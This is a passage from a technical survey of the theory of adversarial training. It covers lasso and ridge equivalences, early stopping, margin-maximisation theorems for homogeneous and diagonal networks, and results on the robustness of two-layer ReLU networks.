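The middle term is a norm penalty whose strength depends on the average size of the residuals. Suppose that all targets are positive, that every feature averages to zero over the training set, and that the weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds its target. The average absolute residual then equals the average target, which is a constant. Ribeiro and colleagues show that, under these conditions, the ℓ∞ solution is a lasso solution for some λ, and the ℓ2 solution is a ridge solution for some λ. No formula converts ε into λ.

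On a data set of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, the coefficients from ℓ∞ adversarial training were nearly the same as lasso's as the strength varied. The coefficients from ℓ2 adversarial training resembled those of ridge regression until ε reached about 0.3, where they all became exactly zero, whereas ridge coefficients only decay towards zero.

The usual bound on lasso's prediction error requires a λ proportional to the noise in the targets, which practitioners seldom know. Ribeiro and colleagues prove a comparable bound for ℓ∞ adversarial training with a radius that does not depend on the noise level. The radius is of order √(log p / n), where p is the number of features. With enough data, it exceeds the interpolation threshold, so the bound does not apply to the minimum-norm interpolator.

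The dual norm also limits how much attacks at test time can increase the error. For a test radius ε′, the root mean squared error under attack exceeds the error on clean inputs by at most ε′‖w‖∗. This guarantee can be looser when the training and test attacks use different norms. Training under ℓ2 attacks controls ‖w‖₂, but the bound for ℓ∞ attacks depends on ‖w‖₁, which can be √p times larger with p features, or 100 times larger with 10,000 features.

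### The path and the stopping time

Even when the robust loss has a single minimiser, two algorithms may take different paths to it, and a run that stops early returns a point on the path. In the example x = (2, 1), under ℓ∞ attacks with ε = 0.1, gradient flow from zero first raises both weights and fits the data point at about (0.40, 0.19), close to the standard training solution of (0.4, 0.2). It then moves along the line of interpolators to (0.5, 0), driven only by the difference in ℓ1 norm.

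On that line the robust loss is ε²‖w‖₁², so the speed of the slide is proportional to ε². Fitting the point takes about 0.3 units of time, and the slide takes about 44. At ε = 0.01 the slide takes about 4,500. A run with a small radius can therefore spend nearly all its time close to the solution that gradient descent would have reached without an attacker. The implicit bias of standard training then describes the returned model better than the minimiser of the robust loss does.

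Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, analyse the stopping time for a related procedure. Their gradient descent minimises the ordinary squared error, with no perturbations during training, and they ask how robust the models along its path are. They assume unlimited data with Gaussian inputs of covariance Σ and targets that come from true weights w₀ plus noise. Gradient flow from zero then follows

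$$w(t)=(I-e^{-t\Sigma})\,w_0 .$$

It learns directions in which the inputs vary a lot before directions in which they vary little. It always ends at w₀, so the model one gets depends only on when training stops.

Early stopping works well against ℓ2 attacks. For small radii, w₀ is optimal. For larger radii it can be arbitrarily worse than the best linear model, but Scetbon and Dohmatob prove that for every radius some point on the path has a robust error within a factor of 1.69 of the best possible. If the inputs have identity covariance, the best point on the path is exactly optimal. In the proof, they compare stopping at time t with ridge regression at a penalty proportional to 1/t, and use an earlier result that the most robust model under ℓ2 attacks is a ridge solution.

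The guarantee fails for attacks of other shapes. Their counterexample has two inputs with identity covariance. The attacker can move the first input by up to ε√m and the second by up to ε/√m, with a joint limit on the two. The true weights w₀ are (1/√m, 1). Because the covariance is the identity, gradient flow follows the straight line from zero to w₀, so it cannot shrink one weight without shrinking the other. For m = 100 and ε = 1, the best point on this path is half of w₀, with a robust error of 0.91. The weights (0, 1), which ignore the vulnerable first input, have a robust error of 0.036. The ratio between the two errors grows without limit as m increases.

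Scetbon and Dohmatob construct a similar failure for ℓ∞ attacks in high dimension. In the counterexample, rescaling the inputs to match the attack, which amounts to giving each feature its own learning rate, restores the factor of 1.69. For ℓp attacks on uncorrelated features, some choice of rescaling and stopping time comes within a factor of 1.12, but finding it requires tuning. The optimiser's geometry thus affects robustness by changing the path, even though every version converges to the same predictor. The theorems do not cover early stopping of adversarial training, where the attack changes with the weights and so alters the path.

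### Exact dynamics in very high dimension

Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, analyses a stochastic version of adversarial training. Each step draws a new example, computes the exact worst ℓ2 perturbation and makes one gradient update. The inputs are Gaussian, or a mixture of two Gaussian classes, and the number of steps is proportional to the dimension d. When d is large, quantities such as the robust error and the length of w stay close, with high probability, to the solution of a system of ordinary differential equations throughout any fixed multiple of d steps, so they vary little from run to run.

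For regression with one Gaussian class, the equations show what the attack does to the dynamics. The average step is that of ridge regression, except that the learning rate and the penalty change during training. The penalty at any moment is

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\varepsilon^2+\varepsilon\sqrt{2/\pi}\,/q}{1+\varepsilon\sqrt{2/\pi}\;q},$$

where q is the length of w divided by the root mean squared error on clean inputs. When the weights are large relative to the error, the penalty is weak and the step mostly improves the fit. When they are small relative to the error, the penalty dominates.

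The result identifies a solution only if q settles to a limit, which Sabelli assumes and supports with simulations. In that case, the component of w along each principal direction of the data settles at the ridge solution for the limiting penalty. With a limiting penalty of 0.1, a direction in which the inputs have variance 1 keeps 91% of its true weight, and one with variance 0.01 keeps 9%. If ε is small enough, the limiting q is the only admissible solution of an equation involving the covariance, the true weights, ε and the step size. The formula for the length of w also includes a contribution from gradient noise, so at a fixed step size w still fluctuates around the ridge solution.

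As the step size tends to zero, this end point approaches the minimiser of the robust error. With noiseless targets and identity covariance, that minimiser equals the true weights when ε ≤ √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 and is zero when ε ≥ √(π/2) ≈ 1.25. Between these values it is a ridge solution. At ε = 1 the ridge penalty is 1, which halves every weight. These radii are small compared with the length of a typical input, which is √d.

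The step size therefore changes the solution, but this is not implicit bias, because the robust error over the whole distribution has only one minimiser for any positive ε. A run with a larger step size settles away from that minimiser. Sabelli also shows that, unlike in standard regression with noiseless targets, no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the minimiser. The theorem does not cover a model that revisits a finite training set and fits it exactly, because every step uses a new example.

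Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The Curse of Overparametrization in Adversarial Training*, study random-features regression with a finite training set. The model is a two-layer network whose first layer stays at its random initial weights, so training changes only the second. They derive an exact formula for the robust test error after adversarial training, in the limit where the number of examples, the input dimension and the number of features grow in proportion. The formula implies that adding many more features than examples can increase robust test error. Ribeiro and colleagues, however, found that minimum-norm interpolators in several linear models became more robust as the number of features grew, so the effect of overparameterisation depends on the setting. Hassani and Javanmard's formula gives the error of the trained model but does not identify an implicit bias of the training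 algorithm.

For classification, *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2023) studies adversarially trained linear classifiers when some training labels are wrong. The data come from two noisy clusters, in a dimension high enough for the classifier to fit even the wrong labels. The paper proves that under moderate ℓp perturbations, both the standard and the robust test error can still be close to the best achievable. This result also bounds the error, but many directions of w could satisfy the bound, so it does not determine which one training selects.

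## Theorems for deep networks late in training

In the regression problems above, the robust loss usually has one minimiser. Deep classifiers are different. If a homogeneous network classifies every training example correctly under every allowed perturbation, scaling up its weights drives the robust exponential loss to zero, and many directions of the weights can have this property. For standard training, Lyu and Li's theorem describes the limiting direction as a KKT point of a margin problem. Lyu and Zhu (2022), in *Implicit bias of adversarial training for deep neural networks*, prove counterparts for adversarial training. (Some indexes spell the first author's name Lv.)

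### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, with no nonlinearity between them. Its output, W_L⋯W₁x, equals w·x, where the vector w is the product of the matrices. The network can therefore represent only linear classifiers, but gradient descent updates the matrices rather than w directly, so it may select a different classifier than it would in a linear model.

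Ji and Telgarsky (2018) prove that, under standard training on linearly separable data, each weight matrix of a deep linear network, divided by its norm, approaches a rank-one matrix, which responds to only one direction of its input. Each layer's output direction aligns with the input direction to which the next layer responds. With the logistic loss, the direction of the product w converges to the direction of largest ℓ2 margin.

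Lyu and Zhu prove that adversarial training by gradient descent leads to the same place. On linearly separable data, the direction of the product converges to the max-margin solution of the original, unperturbed data set. For ℓ2 attacks there is a simple reason why the attack leaves no trace in the limit. The robust margin is

$$\frac{\min_i\, y_i\,w\cdot x_i-\varepsilon\|w\|_2}{\|w\|_2}=\frac{\min_i\, y_i\,w\cdot x_i}{\|w\|_2}-\varepsilon ,$$

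so the attack lowers the margin of every direction by the same amount and does not change which direction is best. On the two points (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), the direction (2, 1) has a margin of about 0.56 without an attack and 0.31 under ℓ2 attacks of radius 0.25, and it is the best direction in both cases.

The conclusion does not extend to ℓ∞ attacks in general. On the same two points with ε = 0.25, the direction of largest robust margin is (1, 0), and a linear model trained by gradient descent converges to that direction. Lyu and Zhu's theorem for nonlinear networks also applies to linear ones and implies that depth does not change this.

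### Nonlinear homogeneous networks

Tsilivis and colleagues restate this second theorem for an exact inner maximisation. Write sᵢ(w) for the lowest score that an attack can give example i:

$$s_i(w)=\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ y_i\, f(x_i+\delta;\,w).$$

The theorem assumes that

- the network is homogeneous in its weights, and small changes of the weights change its output by a bounded multiple (it is locally Lipschitz);
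- training is gradient flow on the robust exponential loss, with no weight decay or other explicit penalty;
- rescaling the weights does not change the perturbations;
- the robust loss tends to zero.

The direction of the weights then converges to that of a KKT point of the problem

$$\min_w\ \tfrac12\|w\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_i(w)\ge 1\ \text{ for all } i.$$

The only requirement on the data is that the network can fit every allowed perturbation of every example and that training achieves this fit. The data need not be linearly separable.

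A KKT point satisfies all the constraints and also has multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0 with

$$w=\sum_i\lambda_i\,\nabla s_i(w),\qquad \lambda_i=0\ \text{ unless }\ s_i(w)=1 .$$

The weights are a combination of the gradients of only the hardest examples. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the margin problem is non-convex for general homogeneous models.

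For a deep linear network, however, the conditions are enough to identify the best solution. Let A be the product of all the matrices after the first, and let x′ᵢ be the worst perturbed version of example i. The equation above, applied to the first matrix, gives W₁ = Aᵀzᵀ, where z = Σλᵢyᵢx′ᵢ. Multiplying by A gives w = ‖A‖²z, so w is a positive combination of the hardest perturbed examples. That is the KKT condition for minimising ‖w‖₂ directly, subject to the same constraints. This problem is convex, so every KKT point is optimal. A deep linear network trained on the two points above under ℓ∞ attacks with ε = 0.25 therefore also tends to (1, 0).

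### Why the margin keeps growing

The main step of the proof is short, and shows where the assumptions enter. Suppose that f is homogeneous of degree L. Because rescaling the weights leaves the worst perturbation unchanged, each sᵢ is homogeneous of degree L too, and Euler's identity for homogeneous functions gives w·∇sᵢ = L sᵢ. Take the robust loss as a sum, 𝓛 = Σ exp(−sᵢ), since averaging would only change the speed of training. No term exceeds the sum, so every sᵢ is at least log(1/𝓛), and therefore

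$$-w\cdot\nabla\mathcal L=L\sum_i e^{-s_i}s_i\ \ge\ L\,\mathcal L\,\log\frac1{\mathcal L}.$$

Under gradient flow, log‖w‖ grows at the rate −w·∇𝓛/‖w‖², and the loss falls at the rate ‖∇𝓛‖², which is at least (w·∇𝓛)²/‖w‖². Once 𝓛 is below 1, combining these facts gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\log\frac1{\mathcal L}\ \ge\ L\,\frac{d}{dt}\log\|w\| .$$

So log(1/𝓛)/‖w‖ᴸ never decreases. This ratio is a smoothed version of the exact margin, min sᵢ/‖w‖ᴸ. With n examples, the two differ by at most log n/‖w‖ᴸ, which goes to zero as the weights grow.

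The smoothed margin cannot grow without limit, because the scores of a network with weights of length 1 are bounded. Its growth stalls only if almost all of the gradient points along w, since any component perpendicular to w lowers the loss without lengthening the weights. Late in training, w is therefore nearly parallel to Σ exp(−sᵢ)∇sᵢ, so it nearly satisfies the KKT equation with λᵢ proportional to exp(−sᵢ). An example whose score exceeds the lowest one by 10 has a multiplier about 22,000 times smaller than the hardest example's, and in the limit only the hardest examples contribute to the sum.

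### FGSM and PGD

Lyu and Zhu's own statement covers ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations generated by approximate attacks such as FGSM, PGD and the fast gradient method (FGM), which moves the input along the gradient instead of its signs. The limit is a KKT point of a problem that maximises the margin on the resulting adversarial examples.

This is a weaker guarantee when the attack misses the worst perturbation, as a network with two ReLU units and no biases illustrates:

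$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1+x_2)-10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-0.2x_1).$$

At the positive example (1, 0), the second unit is off, the score is 2 and the gradient is (2, 1). FGSM with ε = 0.5 therefore moves the input to (0.5, −0.5), where the score is 0.5. At (0.5, 0.5), which is also an allowed perturbation, the second unit switches on and the score is −2.5, so the network misclassifies it. After rescaling, these weights still satisfy the constraint for FGSM examples, so a margin on the examples an attack finds does not guarantee a margin on other allowed perturbations.

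With an exact inner maximisation, every KKT point is robust on the training set at radius ε, because the constraints require it. Standard training has no such guarantee. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir identify settings where every KKT point of the standard margin problem is a non-robust network, even though robust networks that fit the data exist. It is still not known which robust network adversarial training returns, or how well that network performs on new data or against larger attacks.

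### Diagonal networks and the ℓ1 norm

Tsilivis and colleagues use the theorem to show that architecture can change the answer even when it does not change the set of available classifiers. Their diagonal network computes

$$f(x)=\sum_j\big(u_{+,j}^2-u_{-,j}^2\big)\,x_j ,$$

which is a linear classifier with weights wⱼ = u₊,ⱼ² − u₋,ⱼ². Any w is possible. The network is homogeneous of degree 2, and the authors verify that it meets the theorem's other conditions, apart from the loss tending to zero, which they assume.

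By the theorem, gradient flow favours a small ℓ2 norm of the parameters u₊ and u₋. For a positive weight wⱼ, the penalty ½(u₊,ⱼ² + u₋,ⱼ²) is smallest when u₋,ⱼ is zero and u₊,ⱼ is √wⱼ, and for a negative weight the roles are exchanged. In both cases the minimum is ½|wⱼ|. Summed over all coordinates, this is half the ℓ1 norm of w, so the margin problem is to find the classifier of smallest ℓ1 norm that meets the robust constraints. In an ordinary linear model, gradient descent minimises the ℓ2 norm under the same constraints.

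The training dynamics give some intuition for the change. If wⱼ = uⱼ², gradient flow on uⱼ changes wⱼ at the rate −4wⱼ ∂𝓛/∂wⱼ. A large weight therefore changes faster than a small one with the same slope, so the weights on useful features outgrow the rest and the classifier becomes sparse.

Suppose the only training example is x = (2, 1) with label +1, under ℓ∞ attacks of radius 0.5. For non-negative weights, the worst perturbation moves x to (1.5, 0.5), so the constraint is 1.5w₁ + 0.5w₂ ≥ 1. The linear model converges in direction to (0.6, 0.2), the solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm. The solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm is (2/3, 0), which ignores the second feature. Both classifiers withstand the training attack, but on this example the linear model's solution withstands ℓ∞ attacks of radius up to 1.75, while the sparse solution withstands a radius of up to 2, the best possible.

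The difference disappears at larger training radii. For ε below 1, the linear model tends to the direction (2 − ε, 1 − ε), which moves closer to the first axis as ε grows. From ε = 1 up to the limit of separability at ε = 2, it tends to (1, 0), as the sparse solution does. Tsilivis and colleagues prove more generally that, for linear classifiers, the max-margin solutions for all norms coincide at the largest ε that the data allow.

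Whether a small ℓ1 norm helps on new data depends on the problem. Tsilivis and colleagues compare upper bounds on robust test error when some linear classifier w⋆ labels all the data robustly. For ℓ∞ attacks, controlling the ℓ1 norm gives a bound with an attack term proportional to ε‖w⋆‖₁, while controlling the ℓ2 norm gives one proportional to ε√d‖w⋆‖₂, where d is the input dimension. If w⋆ has four weights equal to 1 and 9,996 equal to zero, these quantities are 4ε and 200ε. If w⋆ has no zeros but the inputs are sparse, controlling the ℓ2 norm gives the better bound. Because these are upper bounds, they suggest where one architecture should do better but don't prove it.

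### A KKT point that is not optimal

The theorem proves only that diagonal networks reach a KKT point, not that they reach the smallest ℓ1 norm. Tsilivis and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that earlier techniques could be extended to prove global optimality on robustly separable data.

The single example above is enough to show the gap. Keep only the positive half of the network, so that w = (u₁², u₂²). The margin problem is then

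$$\min_u\ \tfrac12(u_1^2+u_2^2)\quad\text{subject to}\quad 1.5u_1^2+0.5u_2^2\ge 1,$$

and the KKT equation requires

$$u_1=3\lambda u_1,\qquad u_2=\lambda u_2 .$$

One solution has u₂ = 0 and λ = 1/3, which gives w = (2/3, 0) and an objective value of 1/3. Another has u₁ = 0 and λ = 1, which gives w = (0, 2) and an objective value of 1. Both are KKT points, but the second has three times the objective value of the first. The classifier (0, 2) relies entirely on the feature that loses a larger fraction of its value to the attack. On the training example, it withstands ℓ∞ attacks only up to radius 1, half the radius that the best classifier withstands.

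The point (0, 2) is not even a local minimum. If u₁ rises from 0 to 0.1, u₂² can fall from 2 to 1.97, which lowers the objective from 1 to 0.99. This improvement does not appear in the first-order conditions because the score depends on u₁², whose slope at u₁ = 0 is zero.

Gradient flow reaches the bad KKT point (0, 2) only if u₁ starts at exactly zero, because u₁ then stays at zero. A proof of global optimality for diagonal networks must therefore exclude those starting points. Random starting weights avoid them with probability 1, but a run that starts nearby can stay nearby for a very long time. Here log u₁ grows exactly three times as fast as log u₂. Starting from u₁ = 0.001 and u₂ = 1, the weights at a loss of one in a million are about w = (0.02, 27.6), which is almost exactly the direction of (0, 2). The two weights become equal only at w = (1000, 1000), where the loss is e⁻²⁰⁰⁰, or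 about 10⁻⁸⁶⁹. Standard double-precision arithmetic rounds anything below roughly 10⁻³²⁴ to zero, so the computed gradient would reach zero before the weights became equal.

### What a real training run breaks

Several common network components violate the homogeneity assumption. A bias in the first layer preserves homogeneity, because doubling all the weights and biases doubles W₁x + b₁. But the next layer computes W₂h + b₂ from the first layer's output h, so the same doubling multiplies W₂h by four and b₂ by only two. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, also combine terms that scale differently. For standard training, *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends the KKT result to some non-homogeneous networks.

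Normalisation layers, which rescale a layer's outputs to a standard size, cause a different problem. Scaling the weights in front of such a layer up or down does not change the network's output, so the gradient is perpendicular to those weights. Gradient flow therefore keeps their length constant while the final layer's weights grow without limit. The weights in front of the normalisation layer shrink to zero relative to the length of the whole weight vector. The normalised network is undefined when those weights are zero, so a KKT condition at that limit has no clear meaning.

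PGD with sign steps is scale invariant, like exact attacks and FGSM, so scale invariance is less of a concern. But PGD often starts from a random point inside the allowed region, so the same weights can produce different perturbations at different times, which makes the training loss random.

Finite steps and random batches undermine the monotonicity argument. The inequality for the smoothed margin compares two rates of change at one instant, so a step of fixed size can overshoot, especially at the kinks that the attack creates. A step on a random batch follows only the gradient of the examples in that batch and may shrink the margin of the others. The finite-step theorems of Lyu and Li and of Feng and Paudice do not cover ReLU networks under attack.

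Weight decay adds a penalty on the squared length of the weights to the objective. The weights then no longer grow without limit and the robust loss does not reach zero, so the theorem does not apply. A preference for small weights in such a run comes at least partly from the penalty.

The most demanding assumption is that the robust loss tends to zero. The monotonicity argument applies only once the summed loss falls below 1, which for 50,000 training images means an average exponential loss below 0.00002. A run that still misclassifies one training image under attack doesn't meet this condition, because that image alone adds at least 1 to the sum. Even after the summed loss falls below 1, a run may be far from the limit. The smoothed and exact margins can differ by log 50,000 ≈ 10.8 in units of the score, so to guarantee that they agree to within 10%, the lowest score must reach about 108,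 where each example's loss is at most 10⁻⁴⁷.

At the losses that training reaches, the starting point can matter as much as the limit. In the diagonal network above, suppose both parameters start at 0.1. When the loss has fallen to one millionth, the second weight is about 1% of the first, which is close to the sparse solution. If both start at 1, the second weight is still 24% of the first at the same loss. This ratio tends to zero in both cases, but it tends to 33% in an ordinary linear model, so the second run is still closer to the linear model's solution than to its own limit.

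## Theorems for what two-layer networks learn

The theorems above show that an adversarially trained homogeneous network tends to a KKT point of a margin problem, but not which function the network computes there. Several papers give more detail for two-layer networks on data with a simple structure. Most of them study standard training, which involves no attack, so they provide a baseline for how robust the selected solution is.

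### Linear classifiers have a matching norm

For a linear classifier, the distance from a training point to the boundary, measured in the attacker's norm, is y w·x/‖w‖∗. The classifier that withstands the largest attacks therefore has the largest margin in the dual norm. Steepest descent maximises the margin in its own norm. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, combine these facts to show that standard training by steepest descent on separable data, with the exponential loss, converges to a maximally robust linear classifier against attacks in the dual of the optimiser's norm.

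On the two points (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), each optimiser does best against one kind of attack. The table gives the largest attack radius that each solution withstands.

| Optimiser | Limit direction | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign descent | (1, 1) | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Gradient descent | (2, 1) | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

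The architecture can change the matching norm. A linear network built from circular convolutions, which slide one set of weights along the input and wrap around at the end, still computes a linear function, but gradient descent on its layers favours functions with few large Fourier coefficients. Faghri and colleagues show that the resulting classifier resists perturbations whose Fourier coefficients are all capped in magnitude.

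They argue that adversarial training can miss the most robust classifier even at the right radius, because it minimises the average loss. Suppose one model gives each of 100 examples a worst-case score of 0.1, and another gives 99 of them a score of 3 and the last one a score of −4. The summed exponential loss is about 90 for the first model and 60 for the second, although only the second misclassifies an example. This can happen only if the robust loss cannot reach zero.

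### Standard training of ReLU networks can select a fragile solution

In networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a large margin no longer implies robustness. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) considers m training points of length √d in d dimensions, with pairwise inner products that are small compared with d. Points in random directions have this property with high probability. Because the points are far apart, a robust network exists. The paper constructs one that changes its classification of a training point only after an ℓ2 perturbation of size proportional to √d.

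Gradient flow does not find it. Let p be the largest inner product between two training points, in absolute value, and let c be the smaller class's share of the data. If

$$m\ \le\ \frac{d+1}{3(p+1)},$$

then at every KKT point of the standard margin problem, one vector z flips the answer on every training example. The attacker subtracts z from the positive examples and adds it to the negative ones. Its length is at most of order √(d/(c²m)). With balanced classes, nearly orthogonal points and m proportional to d, that is a constant, however long the inputs are.

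An example from the paper shows why a network with a short parameter vector can be fragile. The training points are the d standard unit vectors, each multiplied by √d, with half labeled positive, and the network has one hidden unit per point. Unit j computes ReLU(2xⱼ·x/d − 1) in the robust network and ReLU(xⱼ·x/d) in the fragile one. Both networks add the outputs of the positive units, subtract those of the negative units, and output exactly 1 or −1 on every training point. The fragile network's parameter vector has about half the squared length, so it is the better solution to the margin problem.

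When d = 10,000, each input has length 100. The robust network withstands any perturbation shorter than 50, because the biases keep the other units switched off. In the fragile network, all 5,000 negative units receive an input of exactly zero at a positive training point, so any increase switches them on. A perturbation of length 2.8 can make each of them output 0.0004, and together they lower the score by 2, from 1 to −1.

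The fragile network is only an example, and the proof has to cover every KKT point. At a KKT point, each unit's weights are a combination of training points, with plus signs for points of the unit's own class and minus signs for the others. Moving a positive example against the sum Σyᵢxᵢ therefore lowers the input to every positive unit and raises the input to every negative one. In the robust network, strongly negative biases keep the negative units off. At a KKT point the biases are small, because the same coefficients determine both the biases and the weights. A short first move brings every negative unit to the point of switching on, and a second lowers the score by at least 2. The perturbation can be short because it is spread over m nearly perpendicular directions. Moving a distance a in each direction changes the score in proportion to am, but the perturbation's length is only a√m.

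This argument holds for any width and any starting point from which gradient flow reaches zero loss. Its main restriction is that the training set can contain only about √d random points. In experiments, Vardi and colleagues trained on up to d^1.5 random points in up to 1,000 dimensions. One small perturbation still flipped the network's prediction for every example on or near the margin, and these examples made up at least 92% of the data. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. To approach the limit, they trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, raising the learning rate by 10% every 100 steps.

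### The same solution can generalise well

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, show that the fragile network has done more than memorise a few training points when the data form k clusters. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly orthogonal, all points in a cluster share one label, and the points scatter around their centres with Gaussian noise. The number of training points can be much larger than d, but the number of clusters cannot.

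Given slightly more than k examples, enough to cover every cluster, any KKT point classifies new examples correctly with high probability. But a perturbation of order √(d/(c²k)), where c is now the smaller class's share of the clusters, changes the predicted class of almost all of them. This perturbation points along the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label, so it does not depend on the example or the particular network. A robust network with one unit per cluster exists here too, and withstands perturbations of length √d/8.

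Frei and colleagues compare the trained network with a linear classifier whose weights are that same signed sum of centres. At any input, the linear classifier responds to movement towards any of the k centres, whereas the robust network responds only to movement towards the nearest one. The trained network behaves like the linear classifier in this respect, despite its ReLU units. A nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training point, would be accurate and robust when the clusters are tight. *Feature Averaging* (2024) studies a similar bias of gradient descent towards non-robust networks, on clusters with exactly orthogonal centres.

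### A different activation changes the selected solution

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, propose to change what training selects by changing the activation function. They rescale the data so that the K cluster centres μₖ have length 1 and are exactly orthogonal. Their network is

$$f_p(x)=\sum_j v_j\,\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j\cdot x)^p}{\|w_j\|^{p-1}} .$$

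With p = 1, this is an ordinary ReLU network. A larger p reduces a unit's response to inputs at a wide angle to its weights. The division keeps the network homogeneous of degree 2.

They compare two classifiers that such networks can represent:

$$F(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k\in +}\mu_k\cdot x\Big)-\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k\in -}\mu_k\cdot x\Big),$$

$$F^{(p)}(x)=\sum_{k\in +}\mathrm{ReLU}(\mu_k\cdot x)^p-\sum_{k\in -}\mathrm{ReLU}(\mu_k\cdot x)^p .$$

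The first classifier uses only the average direction of each class, while the second has a separate term for every cluster. Both classify clean data well if the noise is small. At the centre of a positive cluster, F equals 1. An attacker can bring it to zero with a perturbation of length 1/√K, by moving the input 1/K away from each positive centre and 1/K towards each negative one. This attack has little effect on the second classifier with p = 2, because squaring shrinks small contributions. The best attack there is to move halfway towards a single negative centre, a distance of √2/2 ≈ 0.71 for any K. With 100 clusters, the smallest successful perturbation has length 0.1 for the first classifier and 0.71 for the second. Min and Vidal prove both values, up to small corrections for noise.

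That theorem concerns two classifiers written down by hand. The 2024 paper conjectures that gradient flow reaches F when p = 1, and F⁽ᵖ⁾ when p is from 3 up to some limit, provided the network is wide and its starting weights are very small. The paper proves a partial result for a training set containing only the cluster centres. Early in training, while the weights are still small, a positive unit turns towards a sum of the positive centres that activate it, minus the negative ones, each weighted by the (p − 1)th power of its cosine with the unit.

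Suppose a unit has cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 with two positive centres. With p = 1, both centres pull equally, and the unit turns towards their average. With p = 2, the pulls are in the ratio 0.8 to 0.6, which matches the unit's current direction, so it does not turn. With p = 3, the ratio is 0.64 to 0.36, which favours the nearer centre more than the current direction does, so the unit turns towards that centre. This may be why the conjecture starts at p = 3.

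In simulations with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, the trained networks were close to the predicted classifiers, and the one with p = 3 was much more robust. Robustness also improved with p when Min and Vidal trained networks to tell odd from even handwritten digits. But the units did not learn individual digits, so the theory does not explain that gain. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) reports that Min and Vidal's *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (2025) proves a robustness guarantee for gradient flow itself on clustered data, at a radius that does not shrink as clusters are added.

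### A robust limit can be out of reach

Even when the limit is robust, a training run may never get near it. Smorodinsky and colleagues prove this for a network with two ReLU units,

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x+b_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2x+b_2),$$

and two training points, x = 1 with label +1 and x = −1 with label −1. The most robust boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from each point. Gradient flow on the exponential loss converges to it once the average loss is below 0.5. Gradient descent with a fixed step size of at most 0.5 does too, but for almost every starting point the remaining distance shrinks only like 1/ln t after t steps.

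Eventually each unit responds to only one of the two points. Every step then raises w₁ and b₁ by equal amounts, and lowers w₂ by as much as it raises b₂. The boundary is at

$$x^\star=\frac{b_2-b_1}{w_1-w_2} .$$

The numerator tends to (w₁ − b₁ + w₂ + b₂)/2, a constant that depends on the starting weights, while the denominator grows like ln t.

With initial weights w₁ = 2.8 and w₂ = −0.4, zero biases and a step size of 0.1, the boundary starts at 0, where the network is as robust as possible. Training moves the boundary to about 0.19 within 300 steps, then slowly back toward 0, reaching 0.09 after a million steps and 0.045 after a trillion. Infinitely small steps would not help, because the same quantities grow logarithmically with time under gradient flow.

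Smorodinsky and colleagues also ran 10,000 trials with a standard random initialisation, of which 2,368 reached a low loss. In about a tenth of these, the numerator tends to a value above 1. The denominator must then reach about 100 to bring the boundary within 0.01 of the optimum, which takes roughly 10⁴³ steps. They argue that larger networks are unlikely to be faster, but the theorem covers only this network.

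### How adversarial training learns signal and noise

Some theorists study which features a network learns in adversarial training by assuming a model of the data and tracking the weights from random initialisation. Their results describe what the network learns under that data model, but do not characterise the selected minimiser in general.

Li and Li applied this method to adversarial training in 2025. Lee and Chung (2026) build on their work in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*. In their data model, an input consists of several patches, each a vector of d numbers. One patch carries the signal, αyu, where u is a fixed direction, y the label and α the strength. The others contain Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each coordinate. A few training examples carry their signal in another direction, v, which the network cannot detect by construction. Lee and Chung call these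 examples unlearnable and use them to represent images whose robust features a small network cannot capture.

The network cubes the response of every filter w_r to every patch x_p and adds up the results:

$$f(X)=\sum_r\sum_p (w_r\cdot x_p)^3 .$$

During training, the attacker may change only the signal patch, and can weaken the signal but not erase it. Let a be a filter's coefficient on u, and b its response to one noise patch of a positive training example. For small step sizes η, one step of gradient descent changes them by roughly

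$$\Delta a\approx 3\eta g\,\alpha'^3a^2,\qquad \Delta b\approx \frac{3\eta g}{N}\,\sigma^2d\,b^2 ,$$

where α′ is the signal strength left after the attack, N the number of training examples, and g the slope of the loss, which is ½ at a score of zero and fades as the score grows. The 1/N appears because almost all examples share the signal, whereas each noise patch belongs to just one.

A quantity that grows in proportion to its own square stays small for a long time and then shoots up, after a time inversely proportional to its starting value. If the random starting weights have standard deviation σ₀, then up to constants and logarithms the signal takes off after T₀ steps and the noise after T₁ steps, where

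$$T_0\sim\frac{1}{\eta\,\alpha^3\sigma_0},\qquad T_1\sim\frac{N}{\eta\,\sigma_0\,\sigma^3 d^{3/2}} .$$

Lee and Chung assume that α is at least of order σ√d/N^(1/3), which is what puts T₀ before T₁.

Without unlearnable examples, every score is high soon after T₀, the slope g shrinks, and the noise responses stay at their starting scale. The robust test error then tends to zero. This is implicit bias, since the network could also have fitted its training data by memorising noise. Gradient descent learns the signal instead because the signal appears in every example.

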